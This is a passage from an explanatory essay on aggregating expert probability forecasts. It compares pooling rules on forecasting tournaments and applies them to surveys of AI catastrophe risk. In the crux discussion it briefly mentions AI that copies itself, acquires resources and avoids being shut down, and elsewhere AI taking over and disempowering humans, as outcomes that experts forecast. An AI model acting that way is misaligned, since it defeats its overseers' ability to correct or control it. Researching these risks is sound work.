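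Extremizing by 2.5 slightly improved the weighted pool's Brier score but made its log score clearly worse. This is probably because extremizing helped on most questions but produced a few confident mistakes, which the log score penalizes more heavily.

The winner in the last row, the geometric mean of probabilities, is inconsistent. It multiplies the n forecasts themselves, not their odds, and takes the nth root. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, it gives 22%. If the question had asked whether the event would *not* happen, the same two people would have answered 90% and 50%, and the rule would have given 67%. The two results should add up to 100%, but they add up to 89%. The logarithmic pool gives 25% and 75%, which add up to 100%.

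This rule probably won because it always gives a lower number than the logarithmic pool when forecasters disagree. Metaculus questions tend to ask whether something newsworthy will happen, and in the period studied, forecasters overestimated how often the answer would be yes. When the analyst reversed the questions, the rule lost its advantage and did significantly worse. On a later run with newer questions, it no longer beat the logarithmic pool even with the original wording.

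Extremizing had a similar history. A factor of 2.5 was too high, but a factor of 1.5 scored best on recent questions. As Sevilla points out, the analyst has to choose the factor, and choosing it after the outcomes are known will nearly always improve the score. A fairer test is to choose the factor using the last 100 resolved questions and apply it to the next ones. Over about 200 questions, there was no clear difference in accuracy between this method, the median and the plain logarithmic pool. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident afterwards, so there was less for extremizing to correct.

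Underconfidence may also explain much of the logarithmic pool's lead. Its results are usually further from 50% than the linear pool's, so it gets some of the benefit of extremizing without an extra step. Sevilla's approach to separating the two effects would be to give each rule its own best extremizing factor. When an analysis of Metaculus questions did this, with factors from 1 to 3, the two rules had identical Brier scores and the logarithmic pool kept a small lead on the log score. The factors were chosen using the same questions that tested them, but this was true for both rules.

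The advantage also shrank as the forecasters improved. On 330 later questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the Brier score was 0.094 for the linear pool, 0.091 for the median and 0.090 for the logarithmic pool.

None of these comparisons tested how the rules handle zeros, because the data recorded every forecast as a whole percentage from 1% to 99%. They also include many questions on which forecasters roughly agreed, so every rule gave nearly the same answer. A reader suggested repeating the comparison only on questions where forecasts varied widely. That would be a better test for panels with two camps.

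### Twenty-one rules on three sets of questions

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, tested 21 rules. Most were linear pools with unequal weights. For example, some gave more weight to people who stated narrower ranges around their best estimate, and others to people who wrote longer comments or gave more distinct reasons.

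The first set of questions covered 25 findings from the social and behavioral sciences. Participants estimated the chance that a repeat of each study would find the same effect, and other researchers had already done the repeats. The other two sets came from the IARPA tournament. In one, groups of about ten people discussed each question and then revised their answers. The other covered 304 events, and Hanea and colleagues drew random groups of ten from 4,844 participants in the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the tournament.

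Before averaging log odds, they moved answers of 0% and 100% slightly inward, so that rule's scores depend partly on the replacement values.

The rules were similarly accurate. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 on the research findings, from 0.09 to 0.10 for the discussion groups, and from 0.06 to 0.08 on the Good Judgment data, where only six of the rules could run. Hanea and colleagues say that differences this small hardly justify a strong ranking.

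An extremized linear pool was the most consistently accurate. It averages the probabilities, then applies an S-shaped curve that leaves 50% unchanged and moves other values toward 0% or 100%. The plain linear pool was among the worst on at least two of the four measures for each set of questions. The median also did poorly, except on the Good Judgment data, where it slightly beat the plain linear pool. The average of log odds was mediocre on most measures for the research findings.

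Hanea and colleagues suggest that the median did badly because outliers sometimes had useful information. People in the discussion groups had seen the others' reasons and could have moved toward the majority, so someone who still disagreed may have had a good reason.

The winning rule's curve was tuned on the same data used to test it, which gave it an advantage. It also benefited from easy questions. The plain average was on the correct side of 50% more than 84% of the time, and moving a forecast further from 50% helps whenever it is already on the correct side.

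The curve for the research findings would work very badly on rare events. It turns 30% into 6.2%, which may be reasonable for a study that probably won't replicate. But it would turn the example panel's mean of 11.1% into about 0.02%, which is lower than seven of the ten answers. No one could have told from the 25 research findings whether that is too low.

### The XPT's short-range questions

The XPT included questions about extinction by 2100 and others that would resolve within a few years. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Those 38 covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

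The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either formula. The median may have done slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. The questions suited these formulas, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

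Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The biggest surprises were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

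| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal level in July 2025. Given that outcome, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and a log penalty of 3.8, compared with 0.84 and 2.5 for the specialists' forecast of 8.6%.

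Four related surprises are not enough to show that the specialists were better in general. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the specialists more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists.

The correlations between short-range accuracy and forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero, so giving the most accurate participants more weight would not consistently move a pooled long-range forecast up or down. Accuracy over three years may have little to do with accuracy over eighty. It may also be that 38 questions are too few to show who is accurate, and that the participants really differ in ways the scores don't yet show.

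### The winner depends on the number of surprises

When most people on a panel give low answers, the linear pool is usually higher than the logarithmic pool, so it will score better on question sets where many unlikely events happened, such as the XPT's AI questions, and worse on sets where few did.

In the earlier panel, where five people answer 0.1% and five answer 30%, the linear pool is 15.05% and the logarithmic pool is 2.0%. If a tournament had many questions with exactly these answers, the linear pool would have the better Brier score if more than 8.5% of the events happened, which is halfway between the two forecasts. It would have the better log score if more than 6.6% happened. If 7% happened, the logarithmic pool would therefore be more accurate under the Brier score and the linear pool under the log score.

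About 140 such questions would be enough to distinguish forecasts as far apart as the example panel's mean (11.1%) and logarithmic pool (0.64%), if the higher one were right. A large tournament could include that many. The comparisons so far don't settle which rule is more accurate because they contain few sharply divided panels on unlikely events, and averaging over all questions hides how each rule did on those few.

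### How many questions would it take near zero?

It is much harder to tell whether a very low forecast should have been even lower. Suppose each event of a certain kind has probability p, and one forecaster always answers zero while another always answers p. How many questions would we need to tell from their Brier scores that the second forecaster is better?

1. On a question where the event happens, the first forecaster's penalty is 1 and the second's is (1 − p)², so the second is ahead by 2p − p². If the event does not happen, the first forecaster's penalty is 0 and the second's is p², so the second is behind by p².
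2. The event happens with probability p, so the second forecaster's average lead per question is p(2p − p²) − (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p².
3. The lead takes one of two values that are 2p apart, so its standard deviation is 2p√(p(1 − p)).
4. Over N independent questions, the expected total lead is Np² and its standard deviation is 2p√(Np(1 − p)).
5. For the expected lead to be twice its standard deviation, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck, N must be 16(1 − p)/p.

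If p is 0.1%, N is 15,984, or about 16,000 questions.

| True chance of each event | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 140 |
| 1% | about 1,600 |
| 0.1% | about 16,000 |
| 0.01% | about 160,000 |

Even with 16,000 questions, about 16 of which should resolve yes, the forecaster who always answers zero has a 1% chance of getting the better score. With 847 questions, the size of the Metaculus comparison, there is a 43% chance that none of the events will happen, which would give that forecaster a perfect score. With the XPT's 38 questions, that chance is 96%.

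The same method applies to pooling rules. The example panel's logarithmic pool is 0.64% if the analyst replaces the zeros with 0.01%, and 0.26% if she replaces them with one in a million. If 0.64% were right, she would need about 7,000 similar questions to tell from Brier scores that it was more accurate than 0.26%. The questions would also have to be independent. A hundred questions about the same financial crisis would count as far fewer than a hundred independent ones.

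The log score reveals a mistaken zero much sooner, because the forecaster who answered zero gets an infinite penalty the first time one of the events happens. If each event has a true chance of 0.1%, this takes 1,000 questions on average. Until then, that forecaster has the better log score too.

The log score is less helpful for choosing between small positive probabilities. If the true chance is 0.1%, distinguishing a forecaster who answers 0.1% from one who answers 0.01% takes about 11,000 questions with the log score and about 20,000 with the Brier score. Neither is practical, because both scores depend on how often the event happens, and an event this rare provides little information under any scoring rule.

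Questions about rare events also have little influence on the average score when a tournament mixes them with more uncertain questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 questions where the chance is 50% and 50 where it is 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on the other questions gets an average Brier score of about 0.125 (lower is better). Another who answers 5% on every rare-event question but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions gets a better average, about 0.1, even though the first forecaster's performance would require almost perfect foresight about rare events.

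Errors in recording outcomes also limit what tournaments can show about forecasts near zero. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for a system that used an AI search tool to decide how questions had resolved. Suppose such a system mislabels 1% of the events that happen and 1% of those that don't. Events with a true chance of 0.1% will then appear to happen about 1.1% of the time, and a forecaster who always answers 1% will seem more accurate than one who gives the correct 0.1%. A tournament with this error rate would favor rules that keep forecasts away from zero, even when the true chances are close to zero.

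Tetlock and colleagues accept that nobody knows how far forecasting skill extends into very small probabilities. They expect the benefit of their methods for selecting and training forecasters to fall toward zero as events become rarer, but don't know how quickly. They add in a footnote that it could take centuries to learn which forecasters were well calibrated.

### A resolved forecast of nuclear attack

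Survey questions about catastrophes seldom resolve, but one from 2005 has. Richard Lugar, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent questionnaires to 132 security experts and got 85 back. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) reports that 79 respondents gave a probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. One answered 0% and four answered 100%.

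The mean was 29.2% and the median was 20%. The four answers of 100% contributed about five percentage points to the mean. The logarithmic pool is undefined because the panel includes both 0% and 100%. An analyst could calculate one only by changing or removing the five answers of 0% or 100%, and would need the exact numbers for the other 74. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) quotes a group of researchers who asked Lugar's office for the individual answers. The office refused, to protect the experts' privacy.

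No nuclear attack happened in those ten years.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log penalty | Probability it gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Median, 20% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 80% |
| Mean, 29.2% | 0.085 | 0.35 | 70.8% |
| 100% | 1 | infinite | 0% |

The person who answered zero has a perfect score, but that doesn't show an attack was impossible. Someone who says a die can't land on six also gets a perfect score if it lands on three. The lack of an attack rules out only the forecasts of the four people who were certain there would be one. Someone who had thought the median and the mean equally likely to be the right forecast should now favor the median by 53% to 47%.

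The survey's mean five-year estimate for a nuclear attack was 16.4%, so on that estimate five years without one was by far the most likely result. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog about nuclear weapons, read more into the outcome. In December 2009 it noted that the worst had not happened and suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid.

The survey's other questions add little evidence. The mean ten-year forecasts were 32.6% for a major biological attack by terrorists and 39.8% for a dirty bomb (a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material) affecting a large part of a city. Neither happened. If these two risks and the risk of a nuclear attack had been independent, the means would have given a 29% chance that none of the three would occur, and the medians a 38% chance. The three outcomes would then favor the medians by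 a factor of only 1.3. Lugar warned that the risks were not independent, so even this factor overstates the evidence for the medians.

The question about a major chemical attack by terrorists had more zeros. Three experts answered 0% and three answered 100%. To score it, an analyst would first have to decide how many deaths count as "numerous fatalities", since the survey gave no number.

The experts' answers may have been too high. Baxter and colleagues quote Carl Bialik's 2005 comment in the *Wall Street Journal* that arms experts have a natural bias toward overstating risk, because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. If he was right, a rule that gives lower results would have done better on this survey for the same reason that the geometric mean of probabilities once did on Metaculus. Analysts could check this on Metaculus because hundreds of questions had resolved, but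 ten years without a nuclear attack are weak evidence here, because they are about as likely if the true risk was 5% as if it was 10%.

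## How far apart are forecasts of AI catastrophe, and how much does the pooling rule matter?

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts it surveys repeatedly, about a disaster in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

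| Median expert's probability of the disaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary gives medians but not means or quartiles, so it only loosely limits what the other pools could be. A median of 10% means that at least half the experts answered 10% or more, so the mean must be at least 5%. It could be as high as 55%, if half answered 10% and the other half 100%. The logarithmic pool could be zero. On the panel's earlier questions about AI progress, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

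### How much disagreement do the scenarios remove?

Asking experts for a forecast under each scenario separates disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about how dangerous it will be. Suppose progress can only be slow or rapid, and two experts both accept the median forecasts for 2100 of 2% if it is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other gives it 80%, their overall forecasts are 3.6% and 8.4%. Even if each were certain of a different scenario, their forecasts would differ only by a factor of five. Disagreement about progress up to 2030 therefore can't explain a hundredfold gap.

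In a follow-up question, XPT superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Their median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, still below the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption.

The 22 participants in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. If we assume that only AI this capable could cause an existential catastrophe, we can roughly estimate each camp's forecast conditional on such AI by dividing its median probability of catastrophe by its median probability of such AI. The skeptics' forecast rises from 0.12% to 0.13%, and the concerned group's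 from 20% to 23%. The ratio between the two forecasts rises from 167 to 170, so assuming powerful AI arrives removes none of the disagreement.

That study also looked for "cruxes", questions about the next few years whose answers would change people's long-range forecasts. The organizers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

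Arithmetic partly explains why this effect is small. A person's current forecast has to equal the average of her possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. So someone at 0.1% can't think she has more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1% or higher. A skeptic therefore can't expect any question, however good, to bring her close to 20%.

### One wide spread in the XPT

The XPT's two main groups disagreed most about the near future.

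| Event | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, the same scale as in the LEAP question. LEAP's medians of 2% and 10% for 2100 are close to the two groups' medians from 2022, although LEAP used a different panel and attached conditions to its question.

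Forecasts varied much more within each group than the medians differed between groups. Among superforecasters, the highest forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest positive one. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave probabilities between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty.

With all participants combined and the seven zeros left out, the middle 90% of the remaining 156 forecasts run from about one in a million to 37%, with a median of about 1%. The upper end is 37 times the median, while the lower end is about 10,000 times smaller than it. The forecasts therefore look like one wide spread with a very long lower tail rather than two camps. The eightfold gap between the groups' medians is also small compared with the full range, which spans a factor of almost 400,000. However, percentiles can't rule out a dip in the number of forecasts somewhere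 in the middle, which could separate two camps.

Because of this long tail, the pooling rules give different results. The table shows each result as an annual risk from 2023 to 2100, again without the zeros, and as the cumulative risk over those 78 years.

| Pooling rule | Annual risk of AI extinction | Over 78 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.43% |

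At such small probabilities, the geometric mean is practically the same as the logarithmic pool. The mean is 22 times as high. (The 8.9% is somewhat above the mean of the forecasts for the whole period, because converting them to annual risks gives extra influence to the highest ones.)

Only 4% of the participants answered zero, but including them makes the gap between the mean and the geometric mean much wider. Replacing each zero with one in 100 billion, the lowest positive forecast for the whole period, lowers the geometric mean by 57%, to 0.0023% a year. The mean falls only to 0.115% a year, which is 49 times the geometric mean.

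The results also depend on who was sampled. In the tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material on AI risk also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. Some participants may have been reluctant to give an answer far from that number, which would make their answers less independent than they look.

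Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The researchers think this fits people who look for confirming evidence when their forecasts won't be tested soon. But someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2060s would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100, so the first finding alone doesn't show bias.

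### Pooling the 22 answers from 2023

The 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues is the best public dataset for comparing pooling rules on this question because it includes every participant's forecast. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a nearly total collapse, in which the population stays below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. These were the final answers, in percent.

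- Skeptics: 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.02, 0.07, 0.1, 0.12, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1.1 and 2
- Concerned participants: 2.4, 9, 10, 17.5, 18, 20, 30, 30, 30, 35 and 55

The next table pools all 22 answers from the start and the end of the study.

| Pooling rule | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| Median | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.85% | 1.19% |

The final linear pool is ten times the final logarithmic pool, even though nobody answered zero. The choice of rule also affects whether the group appears to have become more or less worried. The mean and the median fell because six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, while the logarithmic pool rose, mainly because of a typing error.

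One skeptic's first forecast was recorded as one in a billion, but the skeptic later corrected it to one in a million. That correction alone would have raised the initial logarithmic pool from 0.85% to 1.16%, so it, rather than the debate, explains nearly all of the apparent increase. It would have raised the linear pool by less than 0.00001 percentage points.

Another skeptic moved from one in 100 million to one in a million after "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes", and admitted the last step had little logical basis. Without that change, the final logarithmic pool would have been 0.97%. A third skeptic calculated a risk of about 0.002% but reported 0.1%, hedging upward for several reasons, including a dislike of forecasting 0%. Reporting the calculated figure would have lowered the pool to 1.0%. The logarithmic pool depends on how many zeros forecasters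 write, and these skeptics had no firm view on that number, although they clearly thought the risk was very low.

The forecasts were not fully independent either. One skeptic, citing the wisdom of crowds, doubled their own forecast because most others were higher. Pooling that answer with the rest counts the others' opinions twice.

Although the organizers built this panel from two opposing camps, there is no gap in the middle of the forecasts. The largest gap between neighboring forecasts, 5.3 in log odds, separates the two skeptics who answered one in a million from the other nine skeptics. Camp membership accounts for about 60% of the variance in log odds, and disagreement within the camps accounts for the rest.

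The two camps stayed far apart throughout the project. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, since each side could summarize the other's best arguments fairly well. The median skeptic had also spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant had spent 31. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited a change outside the debate, which was that governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

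### How many people from each camp?

The organizers drew the skeptics from XPT participants who had put the probability of AI extinction below 1%. They found the concerned participants through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through a wider search for AI safety researchers. To isolate the effect of recruitment on the pooled forecasts, the table assigns everyone their camp's final median, 0.12% for skeptics and 20% for concerned participants, and changes only the proportion of each camp.

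| Skeptics to concerned participants | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Linear divided by logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 16.0% | 7.9% | 2 |
| 1 to 1 | 10.1% | 1.7% | 6 |
| 4 to 1 | 4.1% | 0.35% | 12 |
| 9 to 1 | 2.1% | 0.20% | 10 |

The linear pool falls by a factor of almost 8 between the first row and the last, and the logarithmic pool by almost 39. Recruitment can therefore matter as much as the pooling rule. An organizer who invites four skeptics for every concerned participant and uses the linear pool gets 4.1%, while one who invites equal numbers and uses the logarithmic pool gets 1.7%. Someone who saw only these results might wrongly think the first group was more worried.

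The Forecasting Research Institute observed that the concerned participants put more weight on long theoretical arguments than the skeptics did. One reader suggested that this was partly because anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, while a skeptic can point to the past. Another reader thought this was probably right but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if such an argument barely changes the minds of a group of smart people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it.

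This reply is a reason to give the skeptics more weight, and it is somewhat persuasive because nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters. But several of the concerned participants also had strong public forecasting records, and in the XPT, short-range accuracy hardly correlated with forecasts of catastrophe. It is also unclear how many independent judgments each camp contains. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that people within a camp rely heavily on one another.

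### The camps agree more about broader disasters

The hundredfold gap is in forecasts of extinction or near-permanent collapse by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about less extreme disasters and longer periods. In this table, a "very bad outcome" means that AI, or people using it, causes extinction, cuts the human population by more than half, or leaves median well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. Each pool weights the two medians equally.

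| Event | Skeptics | Concerned | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| AI kills over 60% of humans within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Very bad outcome by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Very bad outcome within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 35.0% | 34.8% |

By the last row, the choice between the two pools hardly matters. The skeptics mostly expect any very bad outcome to come later. Their median forecast for such an outcome between 2100 and 2200 was 12%, compared with 3% for the concerned group. The median year in which skeptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Reporting only the first row could suggest that the skeptics think AI is harmless, although several of them considered even a 1% risk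 high.

Disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their future, doesn't count as an existential catastrophe in the first row unless the population or the economy also collapses. The most worried participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after putting more weight on the possibility that AI takes over without killing everyone, which they now gave a 10% chance. They had not become more confident that humans would stay in charge.

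The word "catastrophic" covers an even wider range. In a 2025 study, 272 AI experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from false information to weapons, and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. According to *New paper*, which announces the results, harm qualified as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. LEAP's threshold is the death of 10% of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people.

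That study's percentages are also linear pools. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, and MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows the average. A few experts who gave most of their points to the catastrophic level could have raised the average a lot. These percentages therefore differ from LEAP's medians in both definition and pooling rule.

The usual order of the groups changes for a much smaller disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's participants about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median forecast was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the general public. Superforecasters' low forecasts of extinction therefore reflect a specific doubt about whether AI could kill nearly everyone, rather than general optimism about AI.

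### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed a much larger and less hand-picked group. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 15% took the survey. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

- The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, and the median was 5%.
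- The second asked for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause it, and the median was 10%.
- The third was the same as the first but limited to the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%.

The second question describes only one way in which AI advances could cause the outcome, so its answer shouldn't be higher than the answer to the first. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. AI Impacts acknowledges that respondents may have been thinking of disempowerment more than extinction, so 5% shouldn't be described as the median researcher's probability of extinction.

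The survey invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people who were especially worried about risk. AI Impacts also checked the respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was the same, 5%. This is good evidence that especially worried respondents didn't produce the median. It is weaker evidence about the mean, which a few very high answers can raise considerably.

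In Kauk's data on a question of this kind, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. News reports sometimes confuse the two. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gives 5% as the "mean prediction". This mistake makes the linear pool look less than a third of its real size, though it would hardly matter on a question where everyone roughly agreed.

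IFLScience quotes the survey's finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a probability "greater than" 10%. The higher figure must include people who answered exactly 10%, because if more than half had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%. A 10% cutoff divides the researchers almost evenly, but they look like one broad group with a preference for round numbers rather than two clusters, since many answered 5% or 10% and the middle 90% of Kauk's answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

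Surveys in 2022 and 2023 asked respondents to divide 100% among five kinds of future. The median for the worst kind was 5% in both years, but the mean, which is the linear pool, fell from 14% to 9%. The 2023 survey invited people from six publication venues, up from two, which may explain part of the fall.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they had not appeared by June 2026.

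### A panel of people who work on existential risk

In February 2026, before an invitation-only summit for leaders in existential risk, 59 attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The question wasn't limited to AI. The mean was 34% and the median was 25%. Half the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

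The pooling rule makes little difference here because nobody gave a very low answer. We can't calculate the logarithmic pool without the individual forecasts, but we can estimate how low it could be. The lowest answers that fit the published range and quartiles are 5% for the lowest quarter of respondents, 14% for the second quarter, 25% for the third and 50% for the highest, which would give a logarithmic pool of about 19%. The mean is therefore at most about 1.8 times the logarithmic pool, compared with 10 times in the 2023 study and at least 22 times in the XPT.

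The rules agree here because of who took part. People who think the risk is one in a million seldom make a career of reducing it, and one commenter on the results complained that the organizers had also invited people partly because their ideas were similar. When a sample leaves out one side of the debate, the answers fall in a narrow range, which can make the pooled forecast look more robust than it is.

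The answers had two peaks, one at 20% to 29% and a smaller one at 50% and above. Some of this split may come from different readings of "disempowerment". One respondent gave extinction less than a 10% chance but considered permanent disempowerment much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences kept a major influence on the future.

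### Pooling public figures

News articles often list famous people's estimates of "p(doom)", a loose term for the probability that AI leads to disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% for Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called all such numbers wild guesses. They may not all be estimating the same event, and Amodei's estimate is for a "catastrophic outcome".

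Pooling them anyway, using the midpoints of the two ranges, gives a median of 19%, a linear pool of 38% and a logarithmic pool of 76%. The logarithmic pool is the highest this time because 99.99% is as far from 50% in log odds as 0.01% is.

Yann LeCun is also on the list, but he gives no number and says only that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If the analyst guesses 0.01% for him, the median falls to 17.5%, the linear pool to 30.5%, and the logarithmic pool to 28%, which is less than half its value without him.

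## What can a pooled probability of AI catastrophe legitimately mean?

Suppose the ten people on the example panel are AI experts forecasting an AI catastrophe. Someone could cite their mean of 11.1% to support four different claims.

- The ten experts' answers averaged 11.1%.
- If every AI expert answered the question, the average would be about 11.1%.
- A government should plan as though the probability of a catastrophe were 11.1%.
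- Catastrophes happen in 11.1% of cases like this one.

An analyst needs only correct arithmetic and a clear label to describe the ten answers. The figure of 0.55% describes the same panel just as accurately if she calls it a median. Either number can mislead if she omits the pooling rule, the question's wording or the number of respondents. All the surveys in the previous section support such descriptions.

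A claim about frequency needs a record of many similar cases, such as the one insurers have for car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has observed. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI, so no survey can show how often it ends in catastrophe.

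A pooled probability of AI catastrophe is at best like the probability of heads on a single toss of a randomly chosen coin, which can be reasonable without being a long-run frequency. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, give the example of two boys with biased coins. Tim has two coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time, and Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. Someone picks a boy at random and then one of his coins, so the probability of heads is 54%. If they pick again before every toss, about 54% of the tosses will land heads in the long run. If they pick once and keep tossing the same coin, 54% is still the right probability for the first toss, but the long-run share will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%.

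### What does the profession think?

To estimate what all AI experts think, an analyst needs to define who counts as an AI expert and find a sample that resembles that group. The study by Rosenberg and colleagues can't provide that estimate because its organizers chose people who disagreed. AI Impacts' 2023 survey comes closest, but about 85% of the researchers it contacted did not take part.

About 1,400 researchers, half of the 2,778 who responded and roughly 7% of those invited, put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. To conclude that the median researcher does too, we have to assume that the people who didn't reply hold similar views.

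AI Impacts has some evidence for this assumption. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few quit when they saw the questions about extinction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to take part and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so a more representative sample might be slightly more worried. Women were also less likely to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

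Some researchers did not take the survey because of their opinions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined because many seemed to take an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation, objects that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Her objection is partly about who counts as a member of the profession, and a higher response rate would not settle that question.

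A few refusals don't show how large the bias is. People who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, which, together with the other evidence, makes it unlikely that the profession's true median is close to zero. We can infer less about the profession's mean and almost nothing about its logarithmic pool.

### Why decisions favor the linear pool

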